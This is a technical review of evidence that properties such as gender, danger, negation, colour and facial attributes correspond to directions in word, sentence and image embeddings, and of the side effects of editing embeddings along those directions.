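Text embeddings come from patterns in how people use words, so a property is most likely to have a direction if it affects which words appear together. Gender and danger have some of the clearest directions in word vectors, and adding "not" to a sentence changes its embedding in a consistent way. The evidence for weight, cost and loudness directions is poor. The evidence for colour depends on whether we mean colour words or coloured objects.

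### Analogies

The best-known evidence comes from analogies. If "king" − "man" + "woman" is close to "queen", then the step from "man" to "woman" should resemble the step from "king" to "queen". This suggests that one direction represents gender in both pairs.

The usual scoring rule makes this evidence look better than it is, because it excludes the three input words as answers. Suppose a toy model stores "man" as (1, 1), "woman" as (1, 2), "king" as (5, 1) and "queen" as (5, 3.5). Then "king" − "man" + "woman" gives (5, 2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.983 with "king" and 0.974 with "queen". The answer is "queen" only because the rule excludes "king". Even without the arithmetic, we would have found "queen" by picking the closest of the other three words to "king". A correct answer may therefore show only that related words lie close together.

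The test can also be too strict. In the toy model, both steps point in the same direction, and the arithmetic misses "queen" only because one step is longer. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of analogies. GloVe, for example, scored much lower on a larger set. Each analogy involves only a few words, so the test doesn't measure whether a direction puts many words in the right order.

### Placing words on a scale between opposites

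Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, tested the order directly. They used GloVe vectors of 300 numbers, trained on about 42 billion words of web text. To get a direction for size, they chose "large", "big" and "huge" for one end of the scale and "small", "little" and "tiny" for the other. They subtracted the vector for each word in the second group from the vector for each word in the first, and averaged the nine differences. Then they projected the vectors for the names of animals, cities and other things onto this average, a method they call semantic projection.

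The subtraction matters because opposites have a lot in common. Suppose a model stores two numbers per word, one for size and one for how often the word comes up in everyday conversation, with "big" at (3, 4) and "small" at (1, 4):

| Word | Stored vector | Projection on "big" alone | Projection on "big" − "small" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 1 |
| Horse | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 3 |
| Whale | (4, 0) | 2.4 | 4 |

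Using "big" alone ranks the horse above the whale, because "big" is an everyday word and "whale" is not. Subtracting "small" removes what the two opposites share. In the real vectors, Grand and colleagues found a median correlation with human ratings of 0.47 with the full method, but only 0.06 when they used one end of each scale.

The ratings came from 52 experiments, each pairing one category with one property, such as animals with danger. In each experiment, 25 people rated every item on a sliding scale whose ends were labeled with the words that defined the direction. Besides the correlation, the team measured how often the projections and the ratings put two items in the same order. The median was 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Disagreement between people explains little of the shortfall, since ratings from one half of the participants typically had a correlation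 of 0.94 with ratings from the other half.

The correlations varied greatly between properties, and often between categories for the same property:

| Property | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Gender | Names 0.94, professions 0.92, sports 0.85, mythological creatures 0.82, clothing 0.81, animals 0.70 |
| Danger | Weather 0.79, mythological creatures 0.72, cities 0.71, animals 0.60, professions 0.45, sports 0.38 |
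| Wetness | Animals 0.79, weather 0.51 |
| Size | Mythological creatures 0.70, animals 0.67, US states 0.35, cities 0.14 |
| Temperature | US states 0.57, weather 0.47 |
| Wealth | Names 0.53, professions 0.53, US states 0.52, sports 0.43, clothing 0.37 |
| Intelligence | Names 0.65, sports 0.61, professions 0.47, cities 0.18, US states 0.11, animals 0.08 |
| Weight | Animals 0.07 |
| Cost | US states 0.02, clothing −0.09, cities −0.16 |
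| Loudness | Animals −0.08 |

The contrast between size and weight is odd, because large animals are usually heavy. If the vectors held general knowledge about animals, both scales should work. The weight scale may fail because words about weight have several unrelated uses. "Light", for example, also refers to lamps, colours and low-calorie food, so a direction built from it may track something other than weight.

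The best result, a correlation of 0.94, is good evidence that the direction separates male from female names, but not that it captures finer differences. The 50 names were 20 common male, 20 common female and 10 unisex names. A method that sorted them perfectly into these three groups, but ordered each group at random, would order about 83 percent of pairs the same way people do. Semantic projection did so for 87 percent.

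Danger in animals is a more gradual scale, but a few extreme items could still produce a high correlation by themselves. Grand and colleagues checked for this in the 32 experiments that were statistically significant on both measures. When they removed the ten items with the most extreme ratings, the median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. This is a fairly good range test, and it suggests that the directions also order items in the middle of the scale to some extent.

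The projections reflect what people write, and they are compared with ratings that record what people believe. A direction that ranks first names by intelligence, with a correlation of 0.65, must reflect a social stereotype, since a person's name does not determine their intelligence. The high score for professions and gender probably reflects both stereotypes and the actual gender make-up of each profession.

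The directions also depend on the words that define them. The nine difference vectors for one property were only loosely aligned, with an average cosine similarity of 0.53 between each vector and the mean of the other eight. So "huge" minus "tiny" is a rather different direction from "big" minus "little", and averaging them hides the difference.

Four other models did no better than the much simpler GloVe vectors. The median correlation was 0.41 with fastText, 0.33 with word2vec, 0.42 with BERT and 0.26 with ELMo. The last two are early models whose vectors depend on context.

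### The word intrusion test

Semantic projection needs someone to name a property first. For directions found without labels, a common check is the word intrusion test, which Yamagiwa and colleagues used on their ICA axes. People see five words in random order. Four score highest on one direction, and the fifth, the intruder, scores high on another. If the four have something obvious in common, people should spot the intruder.

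Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, used this test on word2vec vectors of 512 numbers, trained mostly on news and parliamentary proceedings. They tested both ends of all 512 stored coordinates and of 512 ICA components, which makes 1,024 questions for each. Three people answered them, and the researchers later gave similar questions to language models:

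| Judge | Raw word2vec | PCA | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of three) | 31% | not tested | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28% | 27% | 46% |
| GPT-4 (limited test) | 27% | not tested | 51% |

Guessing would score 20 percent. Musil and Mareček expected a maximum of around 50 percent because most ICA components seem to have a meaning at only one end. On such a component, most words score near zero and a small group scores far from zero on one side. They counted about 361 of the 512 components with this pattern. The rest had a few scattered words on both sides and probably contained mostly noise.

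However, a ceiling of 50 percent leaves out lucky guesses. If every component had a clear meaning at one end and people guessed at the other, they would score 60 percent. Allowing for guesses also gives a better comparison between the two kinds of axis. If people either recognise the intruder or guess at random, a score of 42 percent means they recognised it in about 27 percent of the questions, and a score of 31 percent means about 14 percent. On this estimate, ICA roughly doubles the number of coherent word lists, and just over half of its components have a clear meaning at one end.

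The raw word2vec coordinates are also a useful control because they should behave much like random directions. They still scored well above chance, as the results of Bolukbasi and colleagues would suggest.

The pattern was similar for questions on which all three people agreed. They all picked the correct intruder in 190 of the ICA questions and 90 of the word2vec questions. They all picked the same wrong word in 82 of the ICA questions and 120 of the word2vec questions. Unanimous answers for the raw word2vec coordinates were wrong more often than right, perhaps because the intruder happened to fit with some of the other words.

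Running the test with a language model is cheaper, but the scores are not directly comparable. GPT-3.5 tended to choose words in certain positions, so Musil and Mareček asked each question five times, rotating the words' positions, and required at least three correct answers. A model that guessed independently each time would pass about 6 percent of the questions, while one that always guessed the same word would pass 20 percent. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact percentages.

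Some components have coherent lists of top words that do not correspond to a property in the ordinary sense. One component's top words include Copperfield, Beckham, Letterman and Goliath, which share only an association with the name David. Another groups the abbreviations that news reports use for members of the US Congress, such as "D-Ohio". These components reflect patterns in the training text at least as much as facts about the world.

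Other components are more general, and some can be combined. Musil and Mareček multiplied each word's score on a "sound" component by its score on an "animals" component. The product is large only if both scores are large, and the top words were animal noises such as "growl", "barking" and "purr". Multiplying "sound" by "door" gave "click", "clang" and "creak". These examples are not a random sample, but they suggest that some components remain meaningful beyond their ten highest-scoring words.

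Researchers had used the same test earlier on sparse word vectors, which rewrite each embedding as a longer list made up mostly of zeros. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, lengthened vectors about tenfold in most cases and penalised non-zero entries. The share of intruders that people found rose from 57 to 71 percent. Two years later, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, trained an early kind of sparse autoencoder on word vectors and reported larger gains:

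| Starting vectors | Original | Faruqui and colleagues' method | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| Word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

The 2015 method did much worse here than in its original evaluation. The most likely reason is that Faruqui and colleagues tested only the 25 dimensions with the highest variance in each embedding, whereas Subramanian and colleagues sampled 300 of 1,000 dimensions at random. The comparison also favours SPINE somewhat, because its developers chose its settings to maximise an automatic measure of how coherent the top words were.

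SPINE's 75 percent and ICA's 42 percent are also on different scales. SPINE's values cannot be negative, so each dimension has only one end to test, and a perfect method would score 100 percent. Subramanian and colleagues also found that using 2,000 or more dimensions made the lists more coherent but severely reduced performance on other language tasks. In the extreme case where every word had its own dimension, each dimension would be easy to label, but the vectors would contain no information about which words are similar.

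### Pairs of sentences that differ in one way

A sentence has properties that single words lack, such as tense and negation. In *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, Karwa and Singh (2025) looked for stored coordinates that track these properties. They had a language model write 1,000 pairs of sentences for each of nine properties. The two sentences in each pair differed in that property and as little else as possible. They also made 1,000 pairs of unrelated sentences as a control.

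They ran the sentences through BERT, GPT-2 and MPNet, a relative of BERT, and averaged the final-layer vectors of all the words to get 768 numbers per sentence. They gave each coordinate an importance score from 0 to 1. Sixty percent of the score came from a statistical test of whether the coordinate shifted consistently within pairs. The rest came from how much information the coordinate's value gave about which version of the sentence it came from, and from the coordinate's weight in a linear classifier.

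To see how concentrated the information was, they trained a linear classifier to tell the two versions apart using only the top-scoring coordinate, then the top two, and so on. They stopped when accuracy reached 95 percent of what all 768 coordinates could achieve:

| Property | Example of the change | BERT | GPT-2 | MPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | is → is not | 11 | 6 | 26 |
| Polarity | passed → failed | 8 | 28 | 6 |
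| Tense | flows → flowed | 11 | 76 | 17 |
| Factuality | is red → could be red | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Quantity | two → several | 9 | 8 | 20 |
| Intensifier | easy → surprisingly easy | 19 | 4 | 347 |
| Definiteness | the bird → a bird | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Voice | won → was won by | 30 | 1 | 263 |
| Synonym | calming → soothing | 392 | 26 | 7 |

With all the coordinates, accuracy was at least 90 percent for every property except synonymy, where it was 60 to 74 percent. The low counts for synonyms in GPT-2 and MPNet therefore mean little, because the target accuracy was barely above chance.

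In BERT, coordinate 544 scored 0.9987 for negation, and its values were visibly higher for negated sentences. Coordinate 431 scored 0.99 for polarity. No coordinate reliably tracked synonymy, but the method could not have found one that did. The negated sentence always comes second in a negation pair, whereas two synonymous sentences can go in either order, so labeling them "first" and "second" was meaningless, as Karwa and Singh acknowledge. More fundamentally, synonymy is a relation between two sentences, so a single sentence can't have more or less of it. It is more natural to look for synonymy in the distance between two embeddings.

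### Why a coordinate that shifts with negation may not mean negation

A consistent shift in coordinate 544 is not enough to call it BERT's negation coordinate, because a coordinate can shift consistently and still be a poor guide to whether a particular sentence is negated. Suppose adding "not" always raises a coordinate by 0.1, while its value varies between sentences with a standard deviation of 0.5. The shift would be unmistakable across 1,000 pairs, but judging from this coordinate whether a single sentence was negated would give the right answer only about 54 percent of the time. The effect in BERT is larger, but coordinate 544 alone was still not enough, and the classifier needed 11 coordinates to get close to full accuracy.

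The top coordinates for a property are also not very specific to it. Karwa and Singh detected negation in BERT with 91 percent accuracy using the 25 coordinates that scored highest for tense. The 25 coordinates that scored highest for the unrelated control sentences, where there was no property to find, separated present from past tense with 91.5 percent accuracy. Information about tense must be spread widely across the embedding, so many sets of 25 coordinates would probably do nearly as well as the "tense" ones.

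Sentence length could also explain some of the shifts, because adding "not" and changing "is" to "could be" both make a sentence longer. In GPT-2, the coordinates chosen for negation separated the factuality pairs with 99.75 percent accuracy, as we would expect if some of them tracked sentence length. These coordinates might also track the word "not" itself. A better test would include sentences that are negative without "not", such as "she hardly slept", and sentences that contain "not" but report that something happened, such as "not only did she win".

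Some of the results suggest that the top negation coordinates capture something more general than one word. The polarity pairs swap a word for its opposite, usually without adding "not", and these coordinates separated them with 89.5 percent accuracy in BERT and 95.75 percent in MPNet. This evidence is weaker given how well the control coordinates did on tense.

None of these experiments tested how changing a coordinate affects the model's output. Karwa and Singh leave that to future work, so we don't yet know whether BERT uses coordinate 544 to process negation.

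Their evidence for directions is stronger than their evidence for coordinates. They subtracted one sentence embedding from the other in each pair and trained a classifier to identify the property from the difference. The classifier was right 86 percent of the time across the ten groups, including the control, and most of its errors involved the control and synonym pairs. So adding "not" and changing the tense move embeddings in recognisably different directions, whether or not those directions line up with any coordinate.

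### Using unlabelled directions as search terms

Besides using labels and human judgements, researchers can evaluate directions by testing whether they are useful for a task, even if nobody has named them. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with search in *Latent Terms*. They started from retrieval models, which usually turn queries and documents into embeddings and return the documents closest to the query. They replaced this comparison with BM25, a classical method that matches words, and used the entries of a sparse autoencoder in place of words.

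The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a text through the retrieval model, without changing the model, and take the final-layer vector of each token (a word or word fragment).
2. Use a sparse autoencoder to rewrite each vector as 16 active entries from a dictionary of 32,768.
3. Add up each entry's activations over the whole text and take the square root.
4. Score each document with BM25, treating the entries as words and the results of step 3 as word counts.

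The BM25 score of a document is

Σⱼ *q*ⱼ · IDF(*j*) · *f*ⱼ(*k* + 1) / (*f*ⱼ + *kL*),

where *q*ⱼ and *f*ⱼ are the strengths of entry *j* in the query and the document, *L* corrects for the document's length, and *k* controls how quickly repeated matches stop adding to the score. With *k* = 1.2 and *L* = 1, for instance, raising *f*ⱼ from 1 to 10 only about doubles the contribution. IDF(*j*) gives more weight to rare entries:

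IDF(*j*) = log[(*N* − *n*ⱼ + 0.5) / (*n*ⱼ + 0.5)],

where *N* is the number of documents and *n*ⱼ is the number in which the entry is active. In a collection of a million documents, an entry found in 100 of them has a weight of 9.2, and an entry found in half of them has a weight of 0.

BM25 works well only if some terms are common and many are rare, as in ordinary language. Clavié and colleagues found that the SAE entries roughly follow this pattern, although they trained the autoencoder only to reconstruct the model's vectors on general web text, without examples of queries and matching documents.

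They tested three retrieval models, and plain BERT as a comparison. BEIR is a standard collection of 15 search tasks, scored from 0 to 1 according to how high the relevant documents rank in the top ten. LIMIT is a deliberately simple benchmark that exposes the weaknesses of representing a whole document by one vector. Its scores here are the percentage of relevant documents that appear in the top 20:

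| Model | BEIR, usual scoring | BEIR, Latent Terms | LIMIT, usual scoring | LIMIT, Latent Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 | 2.7% | 51.0% |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 | – | – |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| BERT, not trained for search | – | 0.245 | – | – |
| BM25 on ordinary words | 0.419 | – | 94.9% | – |

Latent Terms beat the usual scoring for Contriever and, only barely, for Nomic, both of which normally compare one vector per text. GTE-ModernColBERT normally compares individual token vectors, and on BEIR this scoring was better than Latent Terms. For comparison, SPLADE-v3, which was trained to produce sparse search terms, scored 0.502 on BEIR.

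Latent Terms use the token vectors before the model combines them into a single vector, so they have access to details that the single vector may have lost. The large gain on LIMIT therefore does not come from a fair comparison of two ways to read the same embedding. The results are evidence more about directions in the token vectors than about directions in the final embedding of a text.

Plain BERT's low score suggests that much of the useful structure comes from training for search. But an entry can improve search results without having a meaning that people would recognise. It helps if it tends to be active in both a query and the documents that answer it, and rarely elsewhere. An entry that responds to several unrelated topics could do this if those topics seldom appeared in the same collection. The experiment also did not compare the dictionary with one made of random directions, whose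 entries looked just as selective in the satellite-image study by Benson and colleagues.

The entries seem fairly easy to describe. Clavié and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, sort all of them into three types. About a third responded to a particular word, such as "bridge". About a tenth responded to a narrow idea, such as buying, whether the text used "buy", "bought" or "purchase". Most of the others covered a broad topic, such as archaeology or software development. The researchers checked 500 of these decisions and agreed with all of them. However, choosing among three broad types is much easier than writing a label that predicts when an entry will be active.

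### Colour in models that learn only from text

Colour is a good test of what a model can learn from text alone, because the model has no visual input. The results depend on whether researchers test colour words or the colours of things. Carter, Keller and Hoffman (2025) review both kinds of study in *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings*.

The main evidence for colour words comes from a 2021 study of BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Abdou and colleagues compared the models' embeddings of words such as "yellow" with CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space designed so that distances roughly match the differences people see. Its axes run from dark to light, from green to red and from blue to yellow.

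One of their methods, representational similarity analysis, computes the similarity of every pair of colours in the model and in CIELAB, then compares the two sets of similarities. If they agree, the colours have a similar overall arrangement in both spaces, with "orange" closer to "red" than to "blue", for example, but this doesn't show that any one direction tracks lightness or redness. Their other method, linear regression, comes closer to showing that such directions exist, because it predicts positions in colour space from weighted sums of the embeddings' coordinates. The embeddings partly matched the colour space under both methods.

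So text-only models arrange colour words somewhat as people see colours. Text can provide this information because people write about orange sunsets and red ones in similar ways. Grand and colleagues point to a parallel in people blind from birth, who may get some of their knowledge of which colours are similar from language.

The colours of objects are harder to predict from word embeddings. Sommerauer and Fokkens trained classifiers on word2vec vectors to predict whether things had properties such as being yellow or dangerous. The classifiers did well on what things do and what they are for, but poorly on perceptual properties, including colour. Lucy and Gauthier found a similar gap with GloVe and word2vec. This is probably because writers seldom mention what readers already know, so text contains few clues that bananas are yellow.

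Other studies, such as one by Chersoni and colleagues, seem to contradict this, but the colour ratings in that study measure how relevant colour is to a concept, not which colour it has. The study used several kinds of embedding to predict human ratings of 535 concepts on 65 features, and colour was among the perceptual features it predicted well. An embedding could indicate that colour matters for bananas and not for justice without indicating that bananas are yellow.

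The same distinction matters for the experiments by Carter and colleagues, who used word2vec and BERT to predict ratings of shape and brightness. They predicted the shape ratings very well, but those ratings measured only how relevant shape is to a concept. Their predictions were less accurate for the brightness ratings, which included how bright things actually look. They had expected a phrase such as "the brightness of charcoal" to bring out more information than "charcoal" alone, but the added context did not improve the predictions. These models are all fairly small and old, so newer ones trained on far more text may have learned more about how things look.

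## Does moving along a direction change only the property it is named after?

Moving along a direction usually changes other properties too. For example, moving a face's embedding along a "smile" direction generally widens the smile, but it may also change the hair or apparent age, and a large enough step can ruin the picture.

The experiment starts with an embedding *x*, a direction *u* and a strength *a*. We compute *x* + *au*, use a second network (the decoder) to turn the result into a picture, and measure what changed. Some side effects are predictable. If *w* is a vector for reading another property from the embedding, that property's score changes by

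*w*·(*x* + *au*) − *w*·*x* = *a*(*w*·*u*).

This side effect is zero only if *w* and *u* are perpendicular, and otherwise it grows with the strength of the step. Other side effects come from the decoder, which is nonlinear, so the same step can change different pictures in different ways.

### Colour edits in SigLIP2

Some edits that sound like a step along one direction are more complicated, as in the colour experiments in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*. SigLIP2 divides a picture into patches and, at its lowest resolution, outputs a 14-by-14 grid of vectors with 768 numbers each. The researchers scaled every vector to length 1 and, without changing SigLIP2, trained a decoder on 115,000 photographs to reproduce the original pixels from these vectors.

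For the colour swap mentioned earlier, they exchanged the red and blue channels in a separate set of photographs and ran both versions through SigLIP2, which gave a "before" and an "after" vector for every patch. Finally, they looked for the 768-by-768 matrix *Q* that best turned each "before" into its "after", subject to two conditions:

*Q*ᵀ*Q* = *I* and *QQ* = *I*.

The first condition limits *Q* to rotations and reflections. The second makes *Q* its own inverse, because swapping the channels twice restores the original picture. On new photographs, decoding the transformed vectors gave nearly the same pictures as swapping the channels before encoding and decoding.

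No fixed step *au* could do this. A strawberry has to become bluer and a blueberry redder, and adding the same vector to both cannot move them in opposite directions. *Q* can, because the two conditions force it to leave some directions alone and reverse the others. If it reversed only one direction *u*, the formula would be

*Qx* = *x* − 2(*u*·*x*)*u*.

A patch with a projection of 3 on *u* would move to −3, a patch at −3 would move to 3, and a patch at 0 would not move. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones, so no single coordinate controls colour. The team also fitted an ordinary linear map without either condition, and it still mostly preserved or reversed directions, so the pattern comes from the embeddings as well as from the conditions.

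A linear map also worked for dimming blue. Repeating this edit should eventually remove all the blue, and further repeats should then change nothing. The map must therefore leave some directions unchanged and shrink the rest a little each time. The fitted map did this, and applying it up to 12 times had much the same effect as removing the blue channel. The size of the change again depends on the picture, since each edit removes more blue from a patch that has a lot of it.

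A third linear map turned embeddings of grey photographs into embeddings of colour ones. It worked well for things with predictable colours, such as skin, grass, trees and sky. Grey photographs contain no colour, so the team concluded that the embedding space reflects which colours objects usually have. However, the decoder learned from ordinary photographs, so it may have added the colours itself after the map removed the signs of greyness.

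The evidence for the quality of these edits is mainly example pictures. The edits also act on a whole grid of patch vectors, which holds far more detail than the single vector many models output for an image.

### Hair, age and lighting in image generators

Researchers first studied editing directions in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers into a picture. The list is not an embedding of an existing photograph, but editing it is simple because the generator already acts as a decoder.

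In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) used labels to find directions for age, gender, smile, pose and eyeglasses. They generated 500,000 faces, scored them with a classifier and kept the 10,000 highest and 10,000 lowest scorers for each attribute. They then fitted a flat boundary between the two groups and edited faces along the direction perpendicular to it. To measure side effects, they edited 2,000 faces and scored all five attributes again. In PGGAN, an early face generator, an edit that raised the age score by 0.50 also moved the gender score 0.35 towards male. It raised the eyeglasses score by only 0.08, but adding eyeglasses made people look much older. The cosine similarity between two directions is the same whichever one is used for the edit, so it alone cannot predict this asymmetry.

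*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) looked for directions without using labels. It worked mainly with StyleGAN, which converts the random list into an intermediate vector of 512 numbers and feeds that vector into every layer. The researchers applied PCA to these vectors and inspected the pictures along each axis. One axis mixed head rotation with gender, but gave a fairly pure rotation when applied only to the first three layers. Another changed lighting, age and hairstyle together, but mostly lighting when restricted to later layers. A third changed hair colour when applied to just two layers. So the effect of a direction depends on which layers it is applied to. Random directions mixed pose and appearance, with no such separation.

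Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, looked at single coordinates instead. StyleGAN2 converts its intermediate vector into thousands of style parameters, each of which controls one channel of one layer. This sets the coordinate axes apart from other directions in the space, as a ReLU does in an image classifier. To find the coordinate for grey hair, for example, the team compared 1,000 grey-haired faces with the average face, ranked the coordinates by how far and how consistently they differed, and checked the top 30 by eye. They found at least one controlling coordinate for 16 of the 26 attributes they tried. Black hair and grey hair had exactly one each. "Young" and "chubby" had none, which is unsurprising for "young" because looking young involves the skin, the hair and the shape of the face.

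Wu and colleagues compared the side effects of edits that changed the target attribute's classifier score by the same amount, so that a method wouldn't appear precise just because its edits were weak. They measured side effects by averaging the changes in all the other attributes' scores, each relative to its normal spread. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, single style coordinates had smaller side effects than the directions from GANSpace and InterFaceGAN. In their grey hair examples, the InterFaceGAN edit added wrinkles and the GANSpace edit aged the rest of the face.

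### Editing with sparse autoencoder directions

Many newer image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, tested whether a single SAE direction can control what these models produce. In each of 1,000 cases, they generated a picture from a prompt and marked the object to change, such as a dress. They then regenerated the picture from the same noise, adding one SAE direction to the object's patches at every step. They measured how much better the object matched a description such as "red dress" and how much the rest of the picture changed.

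They computed a reference direction from the difference between the original picture and a second one generated from a description of the desired result. With their better method of choosing a direction, single SAE directions achieved on average 69 to 82 percent of the reference's improvement, depending on the generator. Both edits were applied only to the object's patches, but the surroundings also changed, by about the same amount in each case. The improvement figures are somewhat inflated because the team picked the best-scoring strength for each case and used SigLIP2 both to choose the direction and to judge the result.

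In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) checked whether SAE entries for CLIP do what their labels suggest. They trained an SAE with 65,536 entries and automatically gave each one the best-fitting label from Broden's 1,197 concepts. Then they gave a blank white picture to LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP, set one entry to a high value, and asked for a one-word description. An entry counted as interpretable if its label fitted better than average, and as steerable if LLaVA's answer was closer to the label than average.

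| | Steerable | Not steerable |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 19% | 20% |
| Not interpretable | 25% | 36% |

Only 19 percent of the entries were both interpretable and steerable, though this number depends on using averages as the cut-offs. A more informative comparison is that 49 percent of the interpretable entries were steerable, compared with 41 percent of the others. A label that fits an entry's activations well is therefore a poor guide to the effect of changing that entry. The results for DINOv2 were similar. One possible reason is that the label describes what activates an entry, while the edit adds the entry's dictionary direction. Yao and colleagues argue that the best vector for reading a property may not be the best one to add.

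Whether an edit changes only the named property also depends on the model. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers edited patch vectors and had a language model describe the picture. Removing a "chocolate" direction from the DINOv2 patches that showed a girl's cookie changed the cookie in the description to a sandwich. In CLIP, editing selected patches often had no effect. When the researchers edited all of CLIP's patches to turn a cat on a sofa into a dog, the description included a person in a blue jacket standing by a fence.

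### Properties that occur together in the training data

Older people wear glasses more often than younger people, so a generator that learns from photographs learns this connection. Shen and colleagues found that age, gender and eyeglasses were strongly correlated in PGGAN's training photographs. The correlations were very similar in the faces PGGAN generated, and the directions for the three attributes overlapped in a similar way.

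The same problem occurs with images of cars. Härkönen and colleagues found that making a car look sportier also tended to put it on an open road, while making it look more family-friendly tended to put it in woods or on city streets. They suggest that this reflects how marketing photographs show cars. *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025) reports that an existing editing method gave a man makeup when the instruction was to add a fringe.

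Shen and colleagues reduced these effects by removing the overlap. If *n*₁ is the age direction and *n*₂ the eyeglasses direction, they moved along

*n*₁ − (*n*₁·*n*₂)*n*₂,

which is perpendicular to *n*₂. Suppose *n*₁ = (1, 0) and *n*₂ = (0.6, 0.8). A step of 2 along *n*₁ raises the age score by 2 and the eyeglasses score by 1.2. The corrected direction is (0.64, −0.48), and moving along it does not change the eyeglasses score. But to raise the age score by 2, we now need a step of 2.5, which takes us further from the original embedding.

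Making two directions perpendicular does not always stop an edit along one from changing the other's property. In StyleGAN's intermediate space, the directions for age and eyeglasses were already almost perpendicular, yet editing age could still add glasses. We therefore need to check the edited images for side effects as well as the angles between directions.

The usual control is to score many attributes before and after the edit. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, divided the average change in the target attribute's score by the average change in the others. Their own method used labelled examples to select SAE entries in a diffusion model. For comparison, they also measured pictures that had been through the model without any edit:

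| Target attribute | No edit | SAE edit |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.68 | 4.47 |
| Beard | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Young | 0.77 | 1.82 |
| Big nose | 0.21 | 1.06 |

The smile edit was fairly precise, but the "big nose" edit changed the other scores, on average, about as much as the target score. For smiling, the SAE edits did better than an earlier method's direction, which also altered identity, hairstyle and gender as the edit strength increased.

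This ratio can hide a serious side effect. Suppose an edit changes the target score by 2, one of 20 other scores by 2, and the remaining 19 not at all. The average change in the other scores is 0.1, so the ratio is 20, even though one of them changed as much as the target. Also reporting the largest side effect, as Wu and colleagues did, would reveal this.

Classifiers can also make the same errors as the generator, because they often learn from similar photographs. If an age classifier associates glasses with age, an edit that adds only glasses will raise its age score. Researchers could check for this by adding glasses to real photographs and seeing whether the score rises.

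### Steps that are too large

A large step along a direction can produce a vector unlike any the decoder received during training. In PGGAN, which takes 512 numbers as input, fewer than one random input in a million has a projection above 5 or below −5 on a given direction. Shen and colleagues found that small gender edits worked well, but larger ones turned the face into a different person.

This is partly because a large step outweighs the original embedding. Suppose *x* and *u* both have length 1 and are perpendicular. With *a* = 1, the edited vector has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of them. With *a* = 3, its similarity to *x* falls to 0.32 and its similarity to *u* rises to 0.95. As *a* grows, different starting pictures give increasingly similar results, which reflect how the decoder renders *u* itself.

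Making an edit stronger may not increase its intended effect. In one example from Xu and colleagues, doubling the strength of an edit to make a dress red did not improve the dress further but nearly doubled the change outside it. Very strong edits can also produce images that are hard to interpret. Kulkarni and colleagues often got noisy images when they set individual SAE entries to a high value and decoded the result with UnCLIP, which generates images from CLIP embeddings.

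The control is to try a range of strengths and measure both the target property and the side effects at each. *SliderEdit++* (2026) does this for editing sliders, checking whether the effect increases steadily, and found that existing sliders often jump abruptly. A strength of 3 can be large in one space and tiny in another, so *Adapters as Data* (2026) expresses strength as a fraction of the original vector's length. In its example of a baldness direction, the hairline receded gradually while skin tone, expression and framing stayed the same.

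Two further checks help to identify a step that is too long. One is to move the same distance along random directions. If the picture deteriorates just as much, the length of the step is probably the cause. The other is to embed the decoded picture with the original model. If the new embedding is far from *x* + *au*, the decoder did not produce a picture that matches that point, so the picture is poor evidence about the direction.

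### What the decoder adds

A picture decoded from an embedding differs from the original photograph even when the embedding has not been edited. *Playing with Vision Embeddings* uses a small version of DINOv3, which represents each picture by 384 numbers. The author decoded an embedding by adjusting the pixels of a generated picture until its own embedding pointed in the same direction. These pictures were more saturated and had more contrast than the originals, and some objects were duplicated or in the wrong place. The author attributes much of this to the way the pictures were generated. Someone who decoded only an edited embedding could easily think that moving along the direction had made the colours more vivid.

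Other combinations of model and decoder tend to produce different results. *Readout Representation* (2025) used a related method to reconstruct pictures from CLIP embeddings, and the results were unstable and often a single colour. This is not evidence that the embeddings contained only colour.

Conversely, an embedding can change a lot while the picture barely changes. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (Asperti, 2026) applied PCA to CLIP embeddings of paintings by people and by AI. The two groups largely separated along the first two axes. Asperti then adjusted the pixels of AI-generated paintings to move their embeddings along the first axis. In four examples, no pixel value changed by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the changes were nearly invisible. Yet the embeddings moved by 0.21 to 0.47 in the plane of the two axes, far enough to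 be obvious on a plot of the two groups.

A decoder that adjusts pixels could exploit the same sensitivity to produce an image that matches an embedding without visibly showing what the embedding represents. The DINOv3 experiment reduced this risk by requiring the match to hold when the image was randomly cropped or otherwise altered.

To separate the decoder's effects from the direction's, we should compare the edited picture with a reconstruction of the unedited embedding, not with the original photograph. He and colleagues found that unedited reconstructions already differed from the originals by 0.17 on a measure of visual difference where 0 means identical. Pictures with the "big nose" edit differed by 0.19, so most of that difference probably came from reconstruction.

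The SigLIP2 colour swap had an even better control, because the team could also decode a photograph whose colours they had swapped in the pixels. The same decoder produced this picture and the one from the edited vector, so its biases affected both equally. The team also fitted the colour maps without the decoder and trained the decoder on different photographs, so the maps could not have been tuned to the decoder's biases. The decoder may still have supplied some of the colour in the colourised photographs. A second, independently trained decoder or a linear probe for colour on the edited vectors could help to settle this.

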